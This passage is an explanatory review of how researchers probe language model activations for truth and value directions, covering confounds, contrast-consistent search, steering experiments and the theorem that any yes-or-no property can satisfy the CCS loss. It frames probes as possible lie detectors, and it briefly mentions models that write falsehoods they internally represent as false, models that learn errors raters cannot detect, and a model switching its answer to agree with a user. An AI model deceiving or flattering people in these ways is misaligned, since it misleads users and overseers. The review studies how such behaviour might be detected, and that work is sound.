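# Surface confounds in language model probes for truth and value

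## How a probe can read the wrong property

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers. To learn what the model represents, researchers often train a probe, a much smaller classifier or regression that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a review is favourable, from these numbers alone. Since about 2022, much of this work has concerned truth, and a smaller part has concerned morality and preference. Researchers use probes because a model's outputs are not always a good guide to what it represents. A model may write a falsehood that its internal state distinguishes from a truth, in which case a probe could work as a sort of lie detector. A probe for value might likewise show which outcomes a model favours, whatever it writes when asked.

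A probe is fitted to predict labels, so it can rely on any property that correlates with them. If the true statements in the training data are also more familiar, a probe can score well by detecting familiarity. Several published directions for truth and value have turned out to track a confound of this kind: negation, sentiment, the probability of the text, a prominent detail of the prompt, or what a particular speaker would likely say.

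### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the computation as a running sum. Each token position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. An activation is the list at one layer and one position. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so researchers who study truth usually take the activation at the end of the statement, where it can reflect the whole statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows earlier work in doing this.

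An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Projecting an activation on a direction means multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products, which gives a single score. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction, so that the score measures how strongly the concept is present and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. A truth direction would then separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false, and a value direction would encode how good, right or preferred something is to the model. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law, since some concepts seem to lie on curves or spread over several interacting subspaces.

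They also describe the superposition hypothesis, that models represent many more features than they have dimensions. If this is right, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the directions for two unrelated concepts may overlap slightly.

### Fitting a direction

The most common probe is logistic regression. It computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the activation, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p works as a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible, and w is the direction. Researchers could use a more flexible classifier, but *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason not to: a nonlinear probe can reach high accuracy through a complicated boundary that matches no direction in the model at all.

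Activations have thousands of dimensions and training sets are often small, so there is usually some direction that sorts the training examples perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found such a direction for all 148 concepts they tried in an image model, with 100 training images each. Many directions then do equally well. Under standard training, logistic regression gradually approaches the one with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

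A simpler method takes the average activation of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the name "mass-mean probes" for probes built on this difference-in-means direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, for paired examples, adding this difference to every negative activation brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared error, than adding any other single vector. The direction is often similar to the one found by regression. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and reports averages of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models. For honesty, the figure was 0.94 in a Llama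 model but only 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more and the regression boundary had rotated to classify more of the difficult cases correctly.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Because PCA uses no labels, this direction need not match the property of interest. In Im and Li's example, it is nearly perpendicular to the direction they wanted. Marks and Tegmark found the same problem in 2023 with LLaMA-2-7B, a small model at the time. Its activations for statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. A principal component also has no inherent sign. As *EasySteer* (2025) points out, v and −v are equally valid, so researchers must use labelled examples to choose between them. Contrast-consistent search, which also needs no labels, uses pairs of texts with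 opposite answers.

### Scores below chance

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it.

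A probe that scores 0.5 may have learned noise, or it may have learned a real property that happens to be unrelated to the label in the test data. A score of 0.05 is easier to interpret. The probe ranks the wrong example higher in 95% of pairs, which noise would not do on a test set of reasonable size. It has therefore learned a property that is negatively correlated with the label in the test data, and reversing the probe's sign would give a score of 0.95.

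Researchers who suspect that a probe follows some other property can therefore use inversion as a diagnostic, by building an anti-correlated test set in which that property points to the wrong label. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built one for obedience to instructions in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. One of their items asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven probes they rebuilt from earlier work scored between 0.03 and 0.17. An inverted score is weaker evidence if no labels were used to set the sign of the probe's direction, because the reversal may then be an accident of fitting.

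### When the confound matches the label

A confound is a property that correlates with the label in the data, so a probe can score well by reading the confound instead of the intended property. The example below uses invented numbers to show how completely this can mislead.

Suppose a model reads descriptions of acts. Each act has a moral value v, which is +1 for good and −1 for bad, and each description has a sentiment s, which is +1 for pleasant wording and −1 for unpleasant. The model's activation is (v, 3s), with value and sentiment on perpendicular axes and sentiment represented three times as strongly. The training data describe every good act in pleasant words and every bad act in unpleasant ones. Every good act therefore has the activation (1, 3) and every bad act has (−1, −3), so the difference in means is (2, 6).

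This direction classifies the training data perfectly, and it would do the same on any held-out examples gathered in the same way. But a good act described in unpleasant words, at (1, −3), scores 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = 2 − 18 = −16, so the probe labels it bad.

| Description | Activation | Score on (2, 6) | Score on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good act, pleasant words | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Bad act, unpleasant words | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
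| Good act, unpleasant words | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Bad act, pleasant words | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

Accuracy and AUROC both fall from 100% to 0% on the crossed cases. Wording contributes 18 to the score, compared with 2 from value, because the strength of the wording signal enters twice, once in the activation and again in the fitted direction. If wording had been the weaker signal, say 0.5s, the same lopsided training would have given the direction (2, 1), and the good act in unpleasant words would still have scored 1.5. A probe can therefore pass a crossed test while relying partly on the confound.

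In this toy case, a confound-matched dataset, in which the confound is equally common in both classes, fixes the problem. With all four combinations in equal numbers, the good acts average (1, 0) and the bad acts (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0) and accuracy returns to 100%. Balancing the data doesn't fix PCA, because wording still varies more than value, which makes the top component the wording axis.

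A probe can rely on a confound even when the target property is easy to read. In the example, value alone would have sorted the training data without error, yet the fitted direction gave wording three times the weight. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a more general result for wide-margin probes. Such a probe will put some weight on a correlated feature even if the concept has its own separate features and these classify every example correctly. The correlated feature only has to separate the few examples nearest the boundary, because a little weight on it pushes those examples further apart and widens the margin.

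Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurate a probe can be when it is trained on the wrong property. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" in their image model, collected pictures without horses that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second probe to pick out such pictures. The second probe never saw a horse in training. Across the 148 concepts, these second probes still identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of that similarity is built in because the researchers used the first probe to select the second one's training pictures, so the result probably overstates how much of an ordinary probe is spurious. It does show that a probe can reach respectable accuracy even when it is trained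 entirely on the wrong thing.

### When only the directions overlap

Balancing the data removes the correlation between the confound and the label, but it does not make their directions perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark describe what happens when a feature varies independently of truth but its direction partly aligns with the truth direction.

A small change to the sentiment example shows the effect. Let value contribute v × (2, 0) and wording s × (1, 3), with all four combinations equally common. The difference in means is (4, 0), which points exactly along the value direction, but scores along it still depend on wording. A good act scores 12 in pleasant words and 4 in unpleasant ones. If the wording signal were three times as strong, the good act in unpleasant words would score −4 and the probe would misclassify it, even though wording and value were uncorrelated in the training data.

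Logistic regression, in its widest-margin form, gives the direction (3, −1) instead. This direction is perpendicular to the wording direction, so the scores no longer depend on wording and the classification is as clean as it can be. But (3, −1) is not the value direction. Adding it to an activation to make the model treat an act as better would also make the wording register as slightly less pleasant. The better classifier and the better estimate of the direction can therefore be different vectors. Marks and Tegmark address this by keeping the difference in means as the direction. When the test data resemble the training data, they tilt only the decision boundary, using the covariance of the activations to allow for the overlap.

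### When the model does not use the property

A probe may also read the intended property and still reveal little about the model's behaviour. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed a model uses whatever a probe can extract from it. But an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe direction that reliably separated evaluation prompts from prompts from another source. Within the evaluation prompts, however, its scores only weakly predicted whether the model would remark on being tested. A direction that sorts evaluation prompts from others well may therefore reveal little about what leads the model to mention being tested.

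The standard check is steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes probes on Qwen 2.5 7B that told hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of up to 0.98, although the model itself missed 79 of the hazardous ones. The experimenters then steered with a related vector, fitted to separate the hazards the model had caught from those it had missed. At the lowest reported strength, this corrected 5 of the 79 misses and made 5 of 65 correct answers wrong, about the same as a random direction. At ten times the strength, it corrected 19 and made 4 wrong, so the information had some effect, but most of the errors remained. Failed interventions are also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy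 changes nothing.

### Why truth is the usual test case

Every check described so far depends on correct labels. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can probe only for concepts they have defined precisely enough to produce good data. The truth of simple factual statements meets that standard. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial sentences whose truth or falsehood their models had very likely learned, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which is false regardless of who labels it. Crossed cases are also easy to make, because inserting "not" automatically reverses the label.

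Labels for moral value and preference are less firm than labels for truth. They come from people's judgments or from the model's own choices, and when a value probe disagrees with them, it may be unclear which is wrong. Rewording an act to make it sound worse can also change what readers think the act is, so even the crossed cases in the sentiment example would be open to dispute if they used real descriptions. Researchers studying value directions therefore take most of their methods, and many of their cautions, from work on truth. Truth is also a limited test case. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", since nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and verifiable.

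## The case for a truth direction

People can label a statement as true or false only if they can check it, which limits any method that trains a model on human judgments. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from this limit. A model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. The paper argues that larger models alone probably wouldn't solve this, because the problem comes from what training rewards rather than what the model can learn.

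Burns and colleagues proposed to look for truth inside the model without labels, using logic to recognise it instead. A clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so if a probe detects truth, the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" should add up to one. They expected few other features of a model's activations to obey this rule, and much of the later criticism of their method is directed at that expectation.

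### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". For a product review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true, but CCS uses no labels showing which one.

The researchers run both texts through the model and record its activation at the last token of each. The two activations should differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, then do the same for the "No" activations. Without this step, a probe that only detected the word "Yes" could follow the rule perfectly by giving 1 to every x⁺ and 0 to every x⁻.

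The probe has the same form as logistic regression, but there are no labels to fit. Training instead minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents that, because it is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. It also has a trivial solution of its own, which is to give 0 to both texts, and the consistency loss prevents that one. Some invented values show how the terms work together:

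| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may differ a little, so the method averages them. In the third row the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, which average to 0.85.

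The loss doesn't determine the probe's sign, because a probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways on each test set and kept the higher figure. This uses labels, and it means that CCS can never score below 50% on a test set. They also described a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe places two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false too. The false side is the one where the probe places this joined statement.

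### What CCS found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, using ten datasets that ranged from sentiment and topic classification to story completion and question answering. They compared CCS with prompting the model directly, after adjusting the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. They also trained a logistic regression with labels on the same kind of activations, to serve as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

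| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Across five models, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model, and its accuracy varied about half as much between differently worded prompts. The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

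The result for GPT-J matters most for later work because it was the only decoder-only model of the six. Like most current chat models, it processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy on it, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe trained with labels reached 78.1%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found truth, so the same paper reports several further checks. A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others, even when the datasets used different words for their answers. Probes trained on Amazon reviews, for instance, averaged 71.8% accuracy when transferred to other datasets. This makes it unlikely that the probes had learned only which label was more often correct in one dataset.

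The researchers also tested whether CCS merely recovers what the model would have answered. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed the label in the middle of each prompt so that the model's output at the final token would contain little information about the answer. CCS still classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method based on those outputs. However, this was a single dataset, and sentiment is an easy case.

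They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers to unrelated questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most of the models were largely unaffected. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to give answers it internally represented as false. They did not test CCS on models that were actively deceiving anyone.

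A simpler method did almost as well as CCS, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. It subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. The researchers concluded that truth is a prominent feature of the activations and therefore easy to find. The result also suggests that much of CCS's success comes from the contrast pairs, more than from the consistency rule.

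### Why unsupervised methods might scale

The larger hope for CCS was that it would work on models that know more than people do. In a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Burns argues that methods relying on human feedback may stop working when models surpass human knowledge, because people can no longer tell which answers are right, but that a method without labels has no built-in reason to stop working at that point. Success on questions that people can check would therefore be better evidence that a method will work on harder questions if it never used the human answers.

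This only helps if the model represents truth. Burns expects it to because truth helps with prediction. A model that has just processed several true sentences should predict that the next one will be true too. If future models learn to predict correct answers to questions that no human can answer, a feature that tracks whether such answers are correct should help them do so.

The main difficulty, as Burns acknowledges in the essay, is that a model trained on human text will presumably also represent what a human would say, and that feature obeys the consistency rule just as well. Burns guesses that the "truth-like" features in models of the time were roughly that and nothing more. Burns proposes searching for every feature that obeys the rule, on the assumption that there are only a few, and then telling them apart by their behaviour on very hard questions. On a question beyond human knowledge,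 the feature for what a human would say should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. Burns credits this idea to Beth Barnes. It seems to depend on people being uncertain about such questions, but people are often confidently wrong, in which case both features would give confident answers.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a label-free method other than CCS matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. It also repeats the criticism that CCS often fails to find knowledge because other prominent features are equally consistent. An alternative to label-free methods is to train on questions easy enough to check and hope that the result carries over to harder ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised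 Elicitation* (2026) evaluates both approaches on datasets built to contain three kinds of difficulty.

### Linear structure in simple statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used labeled data to study whether a model has one representation of truth that covers statements of different kinds. They examined the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They put much of their effort into the data. Each dataset has a fixed template and a single topic: where cities are, what Spanish words mean, or which of two numbers is larger. Little else varies within a dataset, so a probe has fewer confounds to pick up. For the false statements about cities, they sampled wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, some countries might have appeared mostly in true statements, and a probe could have used the country to predict the label. One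 of the authors, a Spanish speaker, removed ambiguous translations by hand. They also tested their probes on rougher datasets from earlier work.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark used a technique called patching to find where a model stores its verdict on a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a request for its label. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. They then reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

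Swapping made a large difference for three groups of activations. The first was at the city's name, where the swap presumably just replaced one city with another. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model had already formed its answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, so the activations there must carry information from earlier in the sentence, and Marks and Tegmark suggested that this includes whether the statement is true. They took the activations for their probes from this group. The pattern was less regular in the 70-billion-parameter model, where it appeared for cities but not for Spanish translations.

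They then presented the statements on their own, without asking the models to judge them, and plotted the two directions along which the activations varied most. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. The plots didn't use truth labels, so truth must have been one of the largest sources of variation left once topic and wording were nearly fixed.

Probes also transferred between very different topics. In both larger models, probes trained on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. This held for every method Marks and Tegmark tried, and the two datasets have no obvious superficial property in common. They also included probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on some of the datasets, so the probability of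 the text doesn't fully explain the results.

Probes transferred better in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and true and false "smaller than" statements along the opposite one, so a probe fitted to either set would have reversed true and false on the other. In the largest model, both sets separated along the same direction. The researchers concluded that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. Three models from one family are weak evidence of a general trend, but this pattern would be expected if a shared representation develops as models improve.

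### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions affect the model's answers. They gave the model a prompt with two labelled Spanish translations and a third to label. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would make the probe score the average false statement like the average true one.

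They measured the effect as a fraction. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

(D after adding the direction − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A score of 0 means the change did nothing, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The directions in the table come from statements about cities, so the test also involves a change of topic.

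| Model | Source of the direction | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Difference in means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model the two directions behave very differently, although probes built on them classify the Spanish statements about equally well. This difference is the main reason Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference in means, and it fits the earlier point that logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from any feature whose direction overlaps with truth. They prove a version of that point for the idealised case where the true and false activations form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. Logistic regression then gives the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the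 difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the clouds' shape. The factor Σ⁻¹ turns this direction away from δ.

Work on erasing information also supports their preference. Deleting a single direction removes everything a linear probe could learn about a binary label only if that direction is the difference in means.

The advantage was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. When the two effects are averaged, the difference in means came out ahead in seven of the eight combinations of model and true/false training data. The exception was the larger model with the cities data shown above.

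One control complicates the causal evidence. A difference-in-means direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark point out that true translations are also far more probable as text, which may explain the effect. But if a direction for probable text can change the model's answers this much, a large effect doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. In the same model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probe more accurate on translations, yet reduced the effect of its direction on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

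### How far one direction reaches

More recent studies support a shared direction over a wider range of statements and show where it fails. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that a probe trained on single-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated true from false in simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt asked whether each statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0. Probes did much worse on statements that required counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about whether the longer statements were correct that the two-city probe's direction didn't capture.

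Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and whether behaviour is ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The same probes failed almost completely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the one with these changed answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions both exist, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove there is no general direction.

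Two truth probes can have a low cosine similarity and still rank statements in much the same way. Researchers sometimes cite low similarity as evidence that the model has separate notions of truth, but ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, and the activations that Ying and colleagues studied varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. When they weighted each dimension by how much the test data varied along it, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one transferred to the other's data, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure.

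The general direction worked less well for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the gap between the log probabilities the model assigned to correct and incorrect answers. Specialised directions widened this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general one narrowed it by 0.07. Marks and Tegmark ran a different test, in which the model labelled statements it was given, so the results don't conflict directly. They leave open whether the model uses its most general truth direction when it answers questions.

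### How training could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) develops an idea Burns had sketched about why a system trained to predict text would come to represent truth. According to the paper's truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that can detect a false claim can better predict the rest of the passage, for example by assigning a higher probability to a second false claim.

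The evidence from real text is modest. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly not having happened, and two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how an article presents an event, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "certainly false". The figures therefore show that denied events cluster, but they don't show that false claims do.

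Their main contribution is a model small enough to analyse completely. It has a single layer, and its training data consist of four-token sequences: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are the correct ones for their subjects. Otherwise, both are random. By the time the model has to predict the second attribute, it can work out from the first whether the sequence is a true one. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate how much this helps. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the sequence is true reduces the prediction loss by

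−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive is small in the second case, but it remains as long as some sequences are false.

The model gets its truth signal by comparing the stated attribute with the one it has memorised. Their contributions to the activation largely cancel if the two match, but both remain if they differ, which makes the activation longer. The leftover part points in a different direction for every subject, so no single direction can yet separate true from false. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, then rescales each activation to a fixed length, which creates a single direction that can.

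Suppose, for example, that every activation has the value 1 in one coordinate, and that the rest of the activation has length 0 for a true sequence and √3 for a false one. The total lengths are then 1 and 2. Rescaling divides each activation by its length, which leaves the shared coordinate at 1 for the true sequence but reduces it to 0.5 for the false one, so that coordinate now separates them. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a true statement, which lowers its loss.

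When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters on data that was 99% true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches. It took longer when false sequences were rarer, and never appeared when there were none. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

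Larger models partly fit the account. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding the difference-in-means direction for truth tended to raise that probability again. Across training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a probe for whether the preceding statements were true improved from an AUROC of 0.47 at step 1,000 to 0.83 at the end. But the improvement was gradual and overlapped with memorisation, and the researchers found no sign that layer normalisation was responsible. The same incentive may well operate in large models, though apparently through a different mechanism.

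### Truth or the kind of text

In this account, a "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. If most of the training text repeated the same mistake, the small model would memorise the mistake and treat a correct statement as the mismatch. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined a related case by training models on mutually consistent errors, and found that the training objective did not filter them out. The study looked at the models' behaviour and not their activations, but it suggests that prediction favours regular patterns in the data, whether or not they are true.

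It is also unclear whether the direction represents the truth of the first statement or the kind of sequence, reliable or random. The truth of the first statement is useful to the small model only for predicting what comes next, which depends on the kind of sequence. In real text, an encyclopaedic style, careful editing or a trustworthy source could also indicate that a sequence is reliable. Ravfogel and colleagues removed all such cues from their data, so their model had to rely on the facts. They showed that a truth direction can arise without stylistic cues, but a large model has those cues available and may combine them with its knowledge of the facts.

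*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that some models also encode whether a sentence is grammatical. It leaves open whether grammatical sentences cluster in training data, as true ones are assumed to. If they do, the same incentive could produce a broader feature for carefully written text, with truth as only one contributor.

If an otherwise accurate article contains one false sentence, a direction for the truth of statements should give that sentence a low score, while a direction for reliable text should give it nearly the same score as the rest. The small model can't be used to distinguish these two interpretations, because the two statements in each of its training sequences are either both true or both false. Its activation at the second subject already carries the truth signal before the second statement is complete, so a probe at that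 point measures how reliable the text has been so far.

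## The case that probes find whatever is prominent

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to obey the consistency rule behind contrast-consistent search (CCS). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) rejected that expectation in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proving that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. They also ran experiments in which CCS and simpler label-free methods classified texts by a random word or a character's opinion instead of the correct answer. They concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth.

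### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

The first theorem is that for any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to every question q, there is a probe that has a CCS loss of zero and gives h(q) as its final answer to each question. For example, h(q) could be 1 when the correct answer is "Yes", or when the question has an even number of letters.

The proof is a substitution. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h(q) on the "Yes" text and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) on the "No" text. Then

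consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0,

confidence loss = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0,

final answer = ½ [h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q).

The confidence loss is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two values inside the minimum is always 0.

A real probe's outputs come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, and the second theorem covers this case. For any probe p and any yes-or-no property g, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose final answers match g on every question. The new probe keeps both of p's probabilities wherever p already agrees with g, and replaces each probability with one minus itself everywhere else. If p gives 0.9 and 0.2 to a pair where it disagrees with g, the new probe gives 0.1 and 0.8. The final answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15, while the consistency loss stays at 0.01.

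This theorem needs a small correction to the confidence loss. The original version rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a probe forced to give every text the same probability does best at 0.4, instead of equally well at 0.4 and 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the example, the corrected term is 0.01 both before and after the change.

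The theorems treat a probe as any function from texts to probabilities. An actual CCS probe is a logistic function of the activations, so it can only track properties that the model represents along some direction, and training may not find all of those. The researchers acknowledge both limits. Burns and colleagues' expectation was about the features that models have, so the theorems don't refute it on their own, but they show that the loss does not favor truth over any other property the model represents in a suitable form.

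### How a random word passes the test

Suppose that every prompt contains a film review and a statement that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative", followed by an irrelevant word. The word is "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, chosen at random. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word. The probe below has zero loss on every pair:

| Review | Last word | Output for "positive" | Output for "negative" | Final answer |
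|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| Unfavourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| Favourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | Negative |
| Unfavourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | Negative |

Its final answers reveal the last word with 100% accuracy and the sentiment of the review with 50%.

A probe that detected only "Banana" would not pass. It would output 1 for both texts in a "Banana" pair and 0 for both texts in a "Shed" pair, so its consistency loss would always be 1, the maximum. The probe in the table instead detects an exclusive-or of the word and the label. It outputs 1 when the text ends in "Banana" or the label is "negative", but not both. Changing the label reverses the output, so the two texts in a pair always get opposite values.

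CCS subtracts the average "positive" and "negative" activations, which removes the label but not this combination. To see why, let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", let l be +1 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The product wl is the combination in the table, and sl is +1 when the label is true and −1 when it is false. Suppose the activation is (w, l, 3wl, sl), so the model represents the irrelevant combination three times as strongly as truth.

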